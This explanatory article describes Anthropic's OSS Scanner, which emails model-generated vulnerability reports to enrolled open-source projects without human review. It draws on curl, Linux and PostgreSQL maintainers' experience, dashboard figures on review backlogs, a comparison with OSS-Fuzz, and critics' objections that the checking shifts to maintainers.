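# Anthropic's OSS Scanner and its unreviewed AI vulnerability reports

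## How vulnerability reports reach open-source maintainers

On 8 October 2026, the AI company Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that uses the company's Claude models to search open-source software for security flaws. Projects that enrol receive the models' reports without a human checking them first. It is unclear whether this gets flaws fixed sooner or shifts the checking to volunteers who are already short of time. On the service's information page, *OSS Scanner* (2026), Anthropic credits human review with sparing projects a large number of false alarms, and offers the new service as a faster option for projects willing to do without that review.

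Open-source software is software whose code anyone may read, reuse and propose changes to. Much of it is included in other products. For example, Apple and Microsoft both ship curl, a tool for transferring data over networks, with their operating systems. A project's maintainers look after it and decide which changes to accept, and many of them work unpaid. Unlike an ordinary bug, a vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use to do harm, such as reading private data or running code on someone else's machine.

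### The life of a report

Anyone, including attackers, can read an open-source project's code, so publishing a flaw before a fix exists puts users at risk. Most people who find flaws therefore follow coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which they report the flaw to the project privately and give it time, by convention 90 days, before publishing details.

Daniel Stenberg (2025), the creator and lead developer of curl, described in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* how the project handles a vulnerability report. The finder submits it through HackerOne, a website for reporting flaws to organisations, where only the finder and curl's security team can see it. The team, at that time seven long-standing maintainers, then triages the report by checking whether the flaw is real, new and serious. Most reports do not pass triage. Some describe ordinary bugs, which the team moves to its public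 list of issues, and others describe no problem at all. Triage takes from hours to several days and usually involves more than one person.

This work is much easier with a reproducer, a small program or input that triggers the flaw. A maintainer can run it and watch the software fail instead of reconstructing the conditions from a description. But a reproducer only proves that something goes wrong. Whether an attacker could benefit from the flaw depends on the project's threat model, its statement of which inputs and attackers it defends against. For example, a program might crash when it reads a malformed settings file. The maintainers may reasonably call this an ordinary bug if only the machine's owner can edit the file, but it may be a vulnerability if the program fetches the file from a stranger's website.

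The curl team and the finder agree on a severity for each confirmed vulnerability, rating the harm it could do as low, medium, high or critical. The severity determines when the fix and the flaw are made public. Under the 2025 procedure, the team put fixes for low and medium flaws into the public code without mentioning security, then announced the flaws at the next scheduled release, at most 56 days away. It held back fixes for high and critical flaws until about 48 hours before a release. Of about eighty vulnerabilities confirmed over roughly five years, the team had rated only two above medium. In late October 2026, the project began handling low and medium flaws in public from the start. Stenberg explains in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that each report now carries the label ASSESS until the maintainers settle on a severity or on NONE.

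In autumn 2026, for example, Luna Tong of Anthropic privately reported a flaw in curl, found using OSS Scanner before curl had enrolled in it. A malicious server could interrupt an upload over HTTP/2, a version of the web's transfer protocol, in a way that made curl keep using memory it had already released. By filling that memory with its own data, the server could make curl run the attacker's code. The report included a complete reproducer. Stenberg wrote that the team rated the flaw high rather than critical because an attack required a particular memory layout, which varies between systems, and an upload of about 135 kilobytes to a server with a valid certificate. A crash was more likely than code execution.

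The team brought its next release forward by a few weeks. A week before the release, Stenberg (2026) announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that a serious flaw existed and gave its identifier, CVE-2026-92392, but no details. A CVE is a public identifier for a recognised vulnerability, used by software distributors, scanning tools and users to refer to the same flaw. The team also planned to give operating-system distributors and paying customers the fix before the release. On 14 October it released the corrected version and published the details, together with fixes for 21 less serious vulnerabilities. Users still had to install the new version to be protected.

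### What a false report costs

A false report goes through the same triage as a true one until someone can show that it is false. To do that, a maintainer has to read the relevant code, try the reproducer if there is one, and consider whether some unusual combination of settings might make the claim true. A hasty dismissal could leave a real vulnerability unfixed. While the report is private, only the few people on the security team can share the work.

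In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) estimated in July 2025 that each report occupied three or four members of the curl team for 30 minutes to three hours each, or between one and a half and twelve hours of work in total. Eight reports had arrived in the previous week. Stenberg worked on curl full time, but some colleagues might have only three hours a week for it, so a single bad report could use up all the time a volunteer had for curl that week.

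Much of the complaint was about "AI slop", machine-written reports that looked plausible but described nothing real. Stenberg kept a public list of 21 examples. One, labelled critical, warned that the code changes for an earlier curl vulnerability were visible on the internet, as all of an open-source project's code changes are. About 20% of the submissions in 2025 were AI slop, and only about 5% had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities. The other three-quarters included what Stenberg called "human slop", equally poor reports that the team could not confidently trace to an AI, so the 20% probably understates AI's role. Since 2019, curl's bug bounty had paid over $90,000 in cash rewards for 81 real vulnerabilities, and Stenberg wondered whether the money also tempted people to submit anything a chatbot gave them.

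### How AI reports changed by 2026

The project closed its bounty on 1 February 2026. By then it was receiving a stream of worthless reports, but AI tools were also finding flaws that other tools had missed, according to a conference talk by Stenberg covered in *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026).

Two months later, the worthless reports had nearly stopped. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, wrote that slop was "not a problem anymore" and that the team was confirming 15 to 16% of reports as vulnerabilities, about three times the share of mid-2025. More of the remaining reports also described real bugs. The end of the bounty may explain some of this, since it removed a reason to send junk. But it doesn't easily explain why maintainers from more than two dozen other projects, including the Linux kernel, Firefox and Python, told Stenberg they saw the same trend. They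 were self-selected respondents to an informal social media poll, but the models had certainly improved in the meantime. On CyberGym, an academic test of vulnerability finding, language models found under 20% of the flaws at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

By the autumn, Stenberg found the reports typically accurate. His remaining complaints were that they ran to hundreds of lines and that the models were still bad at telling a vulnerability from an ordinary bug, though he added that human reporters are too. Reproducers, once laborious for finders to create, had become good and easy to produce.

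Better reports did not reduce maintainers' work. In May 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *The pressure*, quoted Stenberg as saying that curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the rate of 2024. Maintainers can close a worthless report, but they must respond to an accurate one with a fix, an advisory and often a CVE. The curl team accepted no vulnerability reports in July, to rest.

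The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, received many duplicate reports. Its creator, Linus Torvalds, complained in May 2026 that AI reports had made the project's security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable", in a message excerpted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*. Different people were finding the same flaws with the same tools, sometimes on the same day, and maintainers spent their time forwarding reports or replying that the flaw had been fixed weeks before. Torvalds did not want people to stop using AI, but in another part of the message, quoted in GamingOnLinux's *Linux head says AI tools are great* (2026), he asked them to read the documentation, write a patch and add some understanding of their own.

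Anthropic writes in its launch post that maintainers have gone from receiving "mostly slop" to receiving "high-quality bug reports". The first phrase links to Stenberg's complaint of July 2025. The second links to a message from Torvalds, which Willison (2026) dates to 16 July 2026. In it, Torvalds called AI a tool that is "clearly a useful one" and added that this might not have been so clear a year earlier.

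That message is weaker support than it looks. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds rebukes anti-AI stances in the Linux kernel code review process*, the argument was about Sashiko, an AI tool that comments on proposed changes to the kernel, not about vulnerability reports. The developer Laurent Pinchart had suggested that someone triage the comments before they went to the developers who wrote the changes. Roman Gushchin of Google, one of the tool's creators, objected that this would undermine its usefulness, and Torvalds sided with him against what both saw as hostility to AI. The message is relevant to OSS Scanner mainly as a prominent maintainer's view of unreviewed AI output. Even that comparison is loose, because a mistaken vulnerability report can occupy a security team for days, while a mistaken comment on a new change goes to a developer who has the code fresh in mind. Torvalds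 also granted in the same message that AI could be painful for maintainers' workloads. Stenberg's figures from April are better evidence of the quality of the reports themselves.

### Project Glasswing and the reviewed route

Anthropic became a large source of such reports through Project Glasswing, which it started in April 2026 to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had equally capable models. It gave about 50 partner organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was then withholding from the public for lack of adequate safeguards against misuse. By 22 May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and its partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. The partners mostly searched their own software and could fix what they found. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects that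 belonged to other people, and had to report its findings like any other outsider. One flaw it found was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library in billions of devices, and would have let an attacker forge the certificates that browsers use to recognise websites, such as a bank's.

For these projects, Anthropic set up a route with human review. It begins when Claude produces a candidate, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as every distinct crash or "vulnerability hypothesis" before triage, so a count of candidates is not a count of vulnerabilities. Claude also gives each candidate a provisional severity.

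The candidate then goes to one of six outside security firms, although Anthropic's own staff have handled a small number. The firm tries to reproduce the flaw. If it succeeds, it judges whether the flaw is a real vulnerability and rates the severity again, regardless of Claude's rating. The firm then checks for existing fixes and writes a detailed report for the maintainers. This work is slow. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had counted 6,376 reviewed findings out of 37,966 candidates on its public dashboard.

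Last, the project receives the report, which then goes through the usual triage, fix and publication. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* commits the company to labelling reports as AI-discovered, including a candidate patch where it has one, and agreeing on a pace with a project before sending it a large number of findings. Maintainers still assess each report themselves. They may rate the severity differently, in which case Anthropic generally defers to them, or decide that the flaw is outside their threat model and leave it unfixed. A firm's confirmation therefore does not guarantee a fix, and Anthropic's true positive rate includes flaws that maintainers decline to fix.

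The same programme also sends some findings straight to maintainers without the firms' check. In May 2026, more than four months before it launched OSS Scanner, Anthropic said it sometimes did this at maintainers' request. It had already reported 1,129 findings this way. Anthropic now lists maintainers' requests as only one of the occasions for direct reporting. By 2 November the dashboard showed 3,225 findings reported directly, with a warning that they may contain false positives, and 1,862 reported after review. About 63% of the reported findings had therefore gone out without outside review, although Anthropic's disclosure policy describes a report as "generally" a finding that a human researcher has confirmed. These totals cover the whole disclosure programme, not just OSS Scanner, and Anthropic had just revised them downwards after finding duplicates among its own reports.

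## How OSS Scanner works, from enrolment to report

OSS Scanner turns direct reporting into a regular service. A project enrols once, and Anthropic then scans its code periodically and emails the maintainers whatever the models find. The service is part of a wider programme that *Introducing the Anthropic Cyber Mission* (Anthropic, 2026) describes as a long-term commitment to helping defenders, starting with open-source software and critical infrastructure such as power grids and water systems. OSS Scanner is separate from Claude Security, a commercial product that organisations use to scan their own code. Anthropic runs OSS Scanner itself, free of charge, and only for open-source projects it has accepted.

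The idea for OSS Scanner comes from OSS-Fuzz, a free Google service that has tested open-source projects since 2016. OSS-Fuzz uses a program called a fuzzer, which feeds the software huge numbers of malformed inputs until one makes it fail. OSS Scanner uses language models instead. A fuzzer generally detects a flaw only when the software visibly misbehaves, but a model can also read the code and find flaws that cause no crash, such as a login check that users can skip. According to Anthropic's dashboard, the company's wider disclosure programme found a flaw of this kind in the chat software Rocket.Chat that let an attacker bypass the login and gain an administrator's permissions. The drawback is that a model may be wrong about a flaw it infers from reading code, whereas a crash found by a fuzzer has actually been observed.

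### Enrolling a project

To enrol a project, a core maintainer opens a pull request in OSS Scanner's public repository on GitHub, a website where many open-source projects keep their code. A pull request is a proposed change that a repository's owner can accept or reject. The enrolment request adds a folder for the project with a settings file, project.yaml. KIberblick (2026), a German website about AI, lists the requirements in *OSS Scanner: Anthropic verschiebt die Triage*. The project must supply the location of its code, a contact address and a Dockerfile, which is a set of instructions for building a container. A container is an isolated environment that holds a program and everything it needs to run. The Dockerfile must install all the software the project depends on and then build the project.

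Anthropic manually checks that the applicant is a core maintainer. Without this check, an attacker could enrol someone else's project and receive a list of its unfixed flaws, with working reproducers. Enrolment can be quick. According to Stenberg, the curl maintainer Max Dymond opened the pull request to enrol curl at the end of October 2026, and the first reports arrived early on 5 November.

Anthropic also decides whether the project qualifies. It uses criteria similar to those of OSS-Fuzz, which accepts "established projects that have a critical impact on infrastructure and user security". Under the OSS-Fuzz wording, two considerations count in particular. One is exposure to remote attacks, as with a library that processes data from strangers, and the other is the number of users and of other projects that depend on the software. Anthropic adds several factors of its own:

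- the project's age and how often its developers update it
- whether it has a commonly accepted open-source licence
- usage statistics, and how many GitHub users have bookmarked or copied it
- how critical it is to security, and in which sectors
- its criticality score, a measure of a project's importance from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body
- whether the application is complete.

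No single factor decides whether a project is accepted, and Anthropic says it may adjust the criteria. Several criteria measure popularity, which can understate the importance of a small library used inside other products. Anthropic therefore encourages maintainers to add a short sentence explaining why their project is critical to security if this is not obvious. Brand-new projects do not usually qualify, nor do most forks, which are separately developed copies of existing projects. Anthropic intends the service for projects that already keep up with verified reports of high and critical flaws. It can withdraw a project's acceptance at any time.

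### The scan

The scan runs without internet access, so the Dockerfile has to install everything beforehand. Because the container holds a working copy of the software, a model can test a suspected flaw by running the code, without touching anyone else's systems, and can turn a successful test into a reproducer. Network flaws can also be tested offline. The HTTP/2 flaw in curl, for example, required a malicious server, but a tester can run one on the same machine as curl.

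Anthropic promises scans by its "strongest models", and according to KIberblick the launch announcement includes Claude Mythos among them. Stenberg did not think Anthropic officially says exactly which model it uses. Both can be true, because Anthropic's dashboard refers to several "Mythos-class" models as well as the original Mythos Preview. Not knowing the exact model makes it harder for maintainers to compare scans. If a second scan finds more flaws than the first, the code may have become worse, or Anthropic may have switched to a better model.

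Software agents then cross-check the findings. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line. Agents can rerun a reproducer or look elsewhere in the code for a safeguard that the first model overlooked. KIberblick quotes Anthropic's description of the reports as "fully model-generated, without human review or triage".

### What the maintainers receive

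The findings arrive by email as a bundle. Each report contains an explanation of the suspected flaw and a reproducer. Where possible, it also identifies the change that introduced the flaw and includes a proposed patch.

Testers use bisection to find the change that introduced a flaw. The tester takes an old version without the flaw and a recent version with it, then runs the reproducer on a version halfway between them. If the flaw is present there, it entered the code in the earlier half of the history, and otherwise in the later half. Each test halves the number of remaining changes, so ten tests can search about a thousand. The search can fail if, for instance, the older versions no longer build. When it succeeds, the maintainers can work out which releases contain the flaw, which they need for the public advisory. Establishing this otherwise can take some effort, and Stenberg asks curl's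 users to help determine exactly when each confirmed vulnerability entered the code.

Although Anthropic has removed the human check on OSS Scanner's reports, the tool does not change a project's code. Maintainers decide whether to use, rewrite or ignore the proposed patch. TNW (2026) reported a similar rule for scans that Anthropic announced in August 2026, under which a person had to approve every patch before it took effect.

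In curl's case, the project received an automated email reporting 45 security vulnerabilities. The attached archive contained a separate text file for each finding, the reproducers and, in many cases, a patch. The bundle also included 23 findings the scanner classed as ordinary bugs. The scanner rated one of the 45 claimed vulnerabilities medium and the other 44 low. A project would normally receive a different selection after human review, because the outside firms prioritize high and critical findings. An enrolled project may therefore receive many minor reports that would otherwise have stayed in Anthropic's queue for a long time.

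The curl project requested the scan by enrolling. Anthropic's disclosure policy provides for an agreed pace, but curl received all the results at once. Stenberg had to set the pace by entering the findings into curl's public issue tracker over several days.

### Later scans

Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* that the first scan covers the project as it stands and produces the initial bundle. Later scans look for vulnerabilities that new changes have introduced and for older ones that earlier scans missed. A project whose code has barely changed can therefore still receive new reports, particularly since Anthropic plans to improve the service as its models improve.

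Anthropic has not promised a fixed interval between scans. The frequency will depend on factors including demand for the service and how widely people use the project. Maintainers can pause the scans when they need time to catch up.

### Guidance, feedback and leaving

A project can give the scanner guidance on which parts of the code to test, which inputs an attacker might control, how to rate severity, and what kind of patches would be useful. The guidance on inputs lets the project explain the core of its threat model. For instance, the maintainers can tell the scanner to trust a settings file that only the machine's owner can edit.

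Guidance matters more here than with human review, because no outside expert will correct a misunderstanding before the report goes out. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic acknowledges that reports can overstate severity or be wrong about a project's security assumptions. Writing good guidance takes work, and many maintainers have not written down their threat model. Written rules can also go out of date. The curl team, for example, has been gradually raising its threshold for a low-severity vulnerability and now classes more of the unlikely problems as ordinary bugs. A scanner using last year's rules would still report them as vulnerabilities.

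Anthropic's FAQ also covers feedback about findings, though for curl much of that feedback is public anyway. Each finding's public issue has an identifier in the same format as those on Anthropic's dashboard, so anyone, including Anthropic, can see which findings the maintainers accepted or rejected.

To pause the service, a maintainer opens another pull request that adds the line "disabled: true" to the project's settings. Deleting the project's folder ends its participation. A project that leaves returns to Anthropic's standard disclosure process, under which it may still receive some unreviewed reports.

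Leaving does not stop Anthropic from scanning the code. Anyone may examine open-source software, and Anthropic says it regularly scans such projects whether or not they have enrolled. For example, it found curl's HTTP/2 flaw with OSS Scanner before curl joined. By enrolling, a project agrees to receive the unreviewed reports.

### Which checks remain

A person at Anthropic checks the applicant's role and the project's eligibility once, but this check does not cover whether findings are correct. Between the scan and the email, the only checks are the agents' cross-checking and any tests the models have run on the software. The maintainers then triage the findings, and the service's terms make them responsible for doing so.

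The reproducer is the most useful of these safeguards because a maintainer can run it without trusting any model's judgement. The agents may be less helpful for judging whether a failure matters for security. If the first agent gets the threat model wrong, a second agent working from the same code and guidance may well make the same mistake.

An OSS Scanner report includes only Claude's severity rating, because Anthropic doesn't record a firm's rating unless a firm has reviewed the finding. No firm searches for existing fixes either, so the maintainers may have to find out themselves that someone has already fixed the flaw.

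In return, they get the reports sooner. On the reviewed route, a finding waits for a firm to examine it and may then wait again to be reported. Anthropic says that it and the firms have confirmed many flaws that they have not yet had the capacity to report.

| | Reviewed route | OSS Scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks before sending | Usually one of six outside security firms | Software agents only |
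| Speed | Depends on the firms' capacity, with some confirmed findings still waiting | Anthropic sends findings once the scan has produced them |
| Consent | The project need not enrol, but Anthropic aims to agree on a pace before sending many findings | A core maintainer enrols the project and can pause or leave |
| Contents | A report written by the firm, with a candidate patch where available; high and critical flaws come first | A model-written explanation and reproducer, with the introducing change and a patch where possible; may include many minor flaws |

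Anthropic may still have a person review an OSS Scanner finding after the maintainers receive it, confirm it through its standard disclosure programme and notify the project. Until then, the finding has no mandatory 90-day publication deadline. Confirmation can start one, even if the maintainers received the report months earlier.

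## The case for sending reports without human review

Anthropic presents OSS Scanner as a way to avoid the backlog in human review. Its models find possible flaws faster than people can check them, and real flaws stay open to attack in the meantime. Some maintainers have asked to see everything the models find, checked or not. Anthropic considers the reports accurate enough for these maintainers to use, and no project has to enrol. The company is keeping the reviewed route for everyone else and calls the new service "an optional fast track".

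### Finding flaws faster than people can check them

Anthropic cites rising scores on CyberGym, which had passed 85% by October 2026, as evidence that models have become good at this work. In CyberGym's main task, a model gets a real project's code and a description of a known flaw, and must write an input that triggers the flaw. A high score therefore shows that models can locate and trigger a flaw someone has described, but it doesn't measure how often a model searching on its own reports a flaw that isn't there. Scores above 85% also leave the test little room to measure further progress.

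Anthropic's dashboard gives more direct evidence of the queue. Its figures cover the whole disclosure programme, not just OSS Scanner.

| Date (2026) | Candidates | Reviewed | Not reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 October | 29,439 | 6,123 | 23,316 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 6,376 | 31,590 |
| Change | +8,527 | +253 | +8,274 |

In October, the models produced about 8,500 new candidates and the outside security firms reviewed about 250, or one for every 34 that arrived. At that pace, the firms would need more than ten years to clear the candidates already waiting, even if the models found nothing new. But October seems to have been a slow month for reviews. Anthropic wrote in its launch post that people had reviewed about 6,000 candidates in six months, or roughly 1,000 a month. At that rate, clearing the same backlog would take a little over two and a half years, though 1,000 is less than an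 eighth of the number of candidates that arrived in October.

The true backlog is smaller than it appears in the table. Anthropic had already sent 3,225 findings directly to maintainers, so those are no longer waiting to be reported. Some of the remaining candidates will turn out to be false, and others are probably duplicates, since Anthropic has found many duplicates among the findings it reported.

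Anthropic could also pay for more reviewers. If outside reviewers spent 30 minutes to three hours on each candidate, which is Stenberg's estimate for one curl maintainer, 8,500 candidates a month would occupy roughly 27 to 160 people full time. This is a rough guide, because the firms also write the reports and don't know each project's code as well as its maintainers do. Still, it suggests that the shortage of reviewers is partly a decision about cost. Finding that many qualified people might be difficult, but a large company could plausibly pay for them.

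More reviewers alone would not clear the queue, because findings are also delayed after review. By 2 November, the firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 had reached maintainers by the reviewed route. Some of the other 4,000 or so were flaws that the projects already knew about. Part of the delay comes from Anthropic's limited capacity, and part is deliberate, because Anthropic considers how many reports a project already has before contacting its maintainers. OSS Scanner removes both delays for projects that enrol, including the deliberate part meant to protect them from receiving too many reports at once.

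### What waiting costs

Until a project fixes a flaw, anyone who finds it can exploit it. Project Glasswing gave defenders a head start before similar models became generally available, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). A project can't use that time to fix a flaw while the report is waiting for human review.

This reasoning holds only if other people are likely to find the same flaws. If nobody else would find a particular flaw for ten years, a few months in Anthropic's private queue would do little harm. There is good evidence that rediscovery is common, at least in heavily studied software. The duplicate reports that Torvalds complained about came from different people using the same tools, and attackers can use those tools too.

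The firms review high and critical flaws first, so the most dangerous findings should wait less time than the rest. But the firms rely on Claude's provisional severity ratings, which are sometimes too low. Anthropic's dashboard compares Claude's ratings with the firms' for 1,868 findings. Claude rated 438 of them medium or low, and the firms raised 38 of those to high or critical. The firms did not choose these findings at random, so the share of underrated flaws among the waiting candidates could be quite different. Even so, the queue probably contains some serious flaws that Claude rated medium or low. OSS Scanner would report them sooner, but with the same ratings, so a busy maintainer might leave them until last.

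The case for speed is also strong only for projects that have time to act on the reports. If a finding would have spent six months in Anthropic's queue, a project with time to spare could fix it six months earlier, but a project that already has six months of confirmed flaws to fix might not reach it any sooner. This is the best reason for Anthropic's advice that projects should enrol only if they already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

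### Maintainers who wanted everything

Anthropic says it created the service because some organisations asked for everything the models had found in their software, including unreviewed findings. The requests came while it was working with the maintainers of large open-source projects, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure*.

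Maintainers can have good reasons to ask for unreviewed reports. A maintainer who wrote the code may need only a few minutes to judge a claim that would take an outsider hours. Seeing all the findings together can also reveal that several have the same cause and can be fixed with one change. And maintainers about to release a new version may prefer an unreviewed list now to a reviewed one after the release.

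Noah Misch, a developer of the widely used database PostgreSQL, gave Anthropic a statement about the last of these benefits, describing fixes the project had made before a release. If developers fix a flaw in new code before release, the flaw never reaches people who install only finished versions, so the project doesn't have to prepare an emergency update and users don't have to install one.

PostgreSQL's experience this year also shows how such fixes can burden a project. In *Postgres 19 is late, and it's AI's fault* (Haas, 2026), the PostgreSQL developer Robert Haas compared the period from early April to late September with the same period in 2025. Changes to the version under preparation rose from 724 to 1,169, and changes to the previous version, already in use, rose from 248 to 433. Haas attributes the increase mainly to flaws found with language models, which "a huge number of people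 on the Internet" are now reporting. Between 27 August and 15 September, the project removed three large features from the coming version. The release would normally have come out by mid-October, but on 30 October Haas expected it in November at the earliest.

Haas is describing bugs of every kind, from many sources, so the delay is weak evidence about OSS Scanner itself. It does suggest that earlier reports have drawbacks as well as benefits. Users got a more reliable version, but later and with fewer features. Haas also writes that fixing bugs has become easier, though not by as much as finding them.

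In a statement that Pogorelec quotes, Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, called the AI reports of about 18 months earlier "appalling". Arapov said Anthropic's reports, including raw model output, were as good as people's reports and sometimes better. Arapov especially valued reports with a working exploit, a program that uses the flaw to do actual harm. Such a report was "basically job done for an engineer", Arapov said, because the engineer could verify it right away.

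A simple reproducer may only make a program crash, whereas an exploit shows what an attacker could gain. An exploit can still rest on a wrong assumption about the project's threat model. "Job done" can refer only to verification, since the engineer still has to write and test a fix, or at least check the one the model proposes.

Anthropic chose both statements for its launch announcement, where a company has little reason to quote an unhappy user. OpenSSL and PostgreSQL are also unusually well-supported projects, with experienced developers whose employers pay for some or all of their work. Their praise is believable, but a volunteer with three hours a week can't use it to predict their own experience.

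### How accuracy changes the value of review

A reviewer saves maintainers more time when more of the reports are bad. In mid-2025, only about 5% of the reports that curl received described genuine vulnerabilities, so someone who checked 100 of them first could have spared the curl team about 95. According to Pogorelec, penetration testers, who attack software to find its weaknesses, checked 97 serious findings from an early version of OSS Scanner and judged one invalid. At that rate, a reviewer would have to check about 100 reports to spare maintainers one false alarm, and would delay all the others.

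This is probably the strongest part of Anthropic's case, because it explains why review could have been essential in 2025 but not worth the effort a year later. But it applies only where accuracy is that high. The testers looked at findings rated high or critical, while an enrolled project may receive mostly minor ones. Besides removing false reports, human reviewers correct severity ratings and check for duplicates and existing fixes. Without them, a maintainer has to do that work even when a report is true.

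### OSS-Fuzz as a precedent

Anthropic modelled OSS Scanner on OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that has reported machine-found crashes to open-source projects for about ten years without a person checking each one. Maintainers have generally accepted this. This shows that projects will welcome automated reports if the reports are reliable and the project has asked for them, and that human review is not morally required before reporting a flaw.

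Reports from both services include something the maintainer can run, which for OSS-Fuzz is the input that caused the crash. Neither service can guarantee that a failure matters for security. A fuzzer may crash a function in a way that no attacker could, and the maintainers then have to work this out themselves.

The comparison is weaker for what the reports claim. The security newsletter tl;dr sec says OSS-Fuzz has a near-zero false positive rate. This is possible because a fuzzer reports only failures it has observed. A language model also explains the cause, describes how an attacker could use the flaw, and assigns a severity. Running the reproducer confirms the failure but not these other claims. For flaws that cause no crash, such as a missing permission check, even a successful reproducer may show only that the software does what its developers intended.

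OSS-Fuzz and OSS Scanner also differ in who decides what to test. OSS-Fuzz relies on fuzz targets, small programs that feed the fuzzer's data into a chosen part of the code. By writing or accepting a target, maintainers indicate that this part should handle malformed input. OSS Scanner's models can examine any part of the project and infer for themselves what an attacker might control. Maintainers can correct wrong inferences through the project's written guidance, but they have to anticipate the mistakes.

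Google sends out OSS-Fuzz's crash reports without human review, but it has been more cautious with AI. It has added CodeMender, an AI system that studies these crashes and writes patches for them. The patches must compile and stop the crash without breaking anything else, but tl;dr sec reports that Google engineers still review each one by hand during the beta phase before submitting it to a project. OSS Scanner sends model-written findings and patches together, with no human review of either.

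Google's caution may be temporary, because it applies to a test phase. A patch also poses less risk when it is one attachment in a private report that maintainers can ignore. But the history of OSS-Fuzz is much stronger evidence for sending unreviewed crashes than for sending unreviewed explanations, severity ratings and patches.

### Whether every recipient agreed

Voluntary enrolment addresses much of the concern about unwanted reports, but maintainers may not be able to judge the burden before they enrol. Anthropic tells them there is "little downside to signing up if you're eligible", although it acknowledges that many projects are already overwhelmed.

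Anthropic was also sending unreviewed reports long before projects could enrol. On 2 October, six days before the launch, its dashboard showed nearly 5,000 findings reported directly to maintainers. A month later the figure was 3,225, after Anthropic had stopped counting duplicates and some findings it had withdrawn. The lower figure is a better count of distinct flaws, but it understates the work for maintainers, who have to read a duplicate before dismissing it.

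It is unclear how many of those maintainers had asked for the reports. Anthropic writes on its dashboard that it discloses some vulnerabilities directly, without the firms' independent check, and that this "also happens when maintainers specifically request that we provide them un-triaged findings." The word "also" implies other cases, but Anthropic doesn't describe them or give separate totals for requested and unrequested reports.

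The other cases may be less troubling than they sound. The dashboard refers to findings without "the same independent check", so Anthropic's own staff may still have checked them. Luna Tong, for example, reported an HTTP/2 flaw to curl before the project enrolled, and it was one of the most serious in curl's recent history. Few maintainers would want such a report to wait until their project enrolled. But directly reported findings may also include false positives, which a project would have to sort out even though it never asked for the reports.

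Under its disclosure policy, Anthropic aims to send human-reviewed reports "where we can", so sending an unreviewed report to a project that had not requested it would not necessarily break the policy. Consent is a good defence of OSS Scanner, but because such reports are possible, it is not yet a good defence of Anthropic's direct reporting as a whole. The company could settle the matter by publishing how many of the 3,225 findings went to projects that had requested them.

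### Automating triage and patching

Anthropic does not expect people to triage and patch flaws as fast as models find them. Johnson reports that the company's long-term goal is to automate most of that work and to develop new security architectures and coding standards. Better architecture could reduce the number of flaws that need a patch, for instance by isolating the parts of a program that handle untrusted data.

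When Anthropic announced its wider cyber programme, it wrote that the partners in Project Glasswing had found many vulnerabilities but that this had not yet reduced cyber risk sufficiently. OSS Scanner automates part of the remaining work. However, software would also have to assess severity and threat models reliably to take over most triage, and the scanner's reports can still get both wrong.

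## The objection that checking moves to maintainers

Critics of OSS Scanner mostly accept that Anthropic's models find more than people can check, but they object to who has to do the checking. In its report of 9 October 2026, the AI news site Implicator criticised the service for passing the checking to maintainers and noted that nobody had published an independent audit of the scanner's output. A day later, KIberblick made a fuller case, arguing that Anthropic was solving its own problem and that whether the service also solves the maintainers' problem depends on how much time they have. It accepted that nobody has to take part, but objected that the service helps the projects that need it least, that the projects bear the risk, and that unreviewed findings have no deadline.

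Other outlets noted the lack of human review without necessarily objecting to it. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) called the reports "unreviewed". TNW's *Anthropic signs CrowdStrike, Hitachi and 9 more to defend power and water* (Constantin, 2026) mentioned the missing human check alongside Anthropic's $1,000 limit on its liability. The security company VulnCheck has tracked Anthropic's findings since April and is generally sceptical of them. A month after the launch, its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) repeated the charge that the service shifts validation work to maintainers.

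Put together, the critics' argument runs as follows:

- Someone has to check each report, and Anthropic no longer has people do this before it sends reports to enrolled projects.
- The work therefore falls to the maintainers, who also have to fix whatever turns out to be real.
- Maintainers cannot know in advance how good the reports will be, because no independent party has audited them.
- The projects that can cope with all this are the ones that need the service least.

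### How much of the checking moves

Maintainers also triage reports that security firms have reviewed, so dropping that review does not give them an entirely new job. If a report is true, new and correctly rated, they do roughly the same work either way.

The extra work comes from reports that a firm would have stopped, corrected or left in the queue. Some are false or duplicates, and others exaggerate the severity. The largest group may be minor findings, which the firms reach last. KIberblick expects minor findings to cause most of the tedious triage work, and notes that Anthropic had published no figures on how many a project should expect or how often they are right. In the first bundle sent to curl, the scanner rated all but one of the claimed vulnerabilities low, which suggests that this concern was justified.

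KIberblick also points out that the people who must write the fix have to do the checking. On the reviewed route, a firm can check new findings while the maintainers fix earlier ones. Without the firm, the same few people do both, so checking takes time away from fixing. Anthropic can hire another firm if it needs more reviewers, but a volunteer project can't quickly find another person who knows the code and whom it trusts with unfixed vulnerabilities.

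Patches were already lagging behind reports before most projects had a chance to enrol. By 2 November, maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 findings reported to them, according to Anthropic's dashboard, which covers the whole disclosure programme. Many of the newer findings may be unpatched only because patches take time.

### Whether a reproducer makes checking quick

The usual reply is that a maintainer can run the reproducer and see the flaw. KIberblick grants that a project with its own security team can quickly check a finding that comes with a working exploit. Anton Arapov praised Anthropic's reports to OpenSSL for the same reason.

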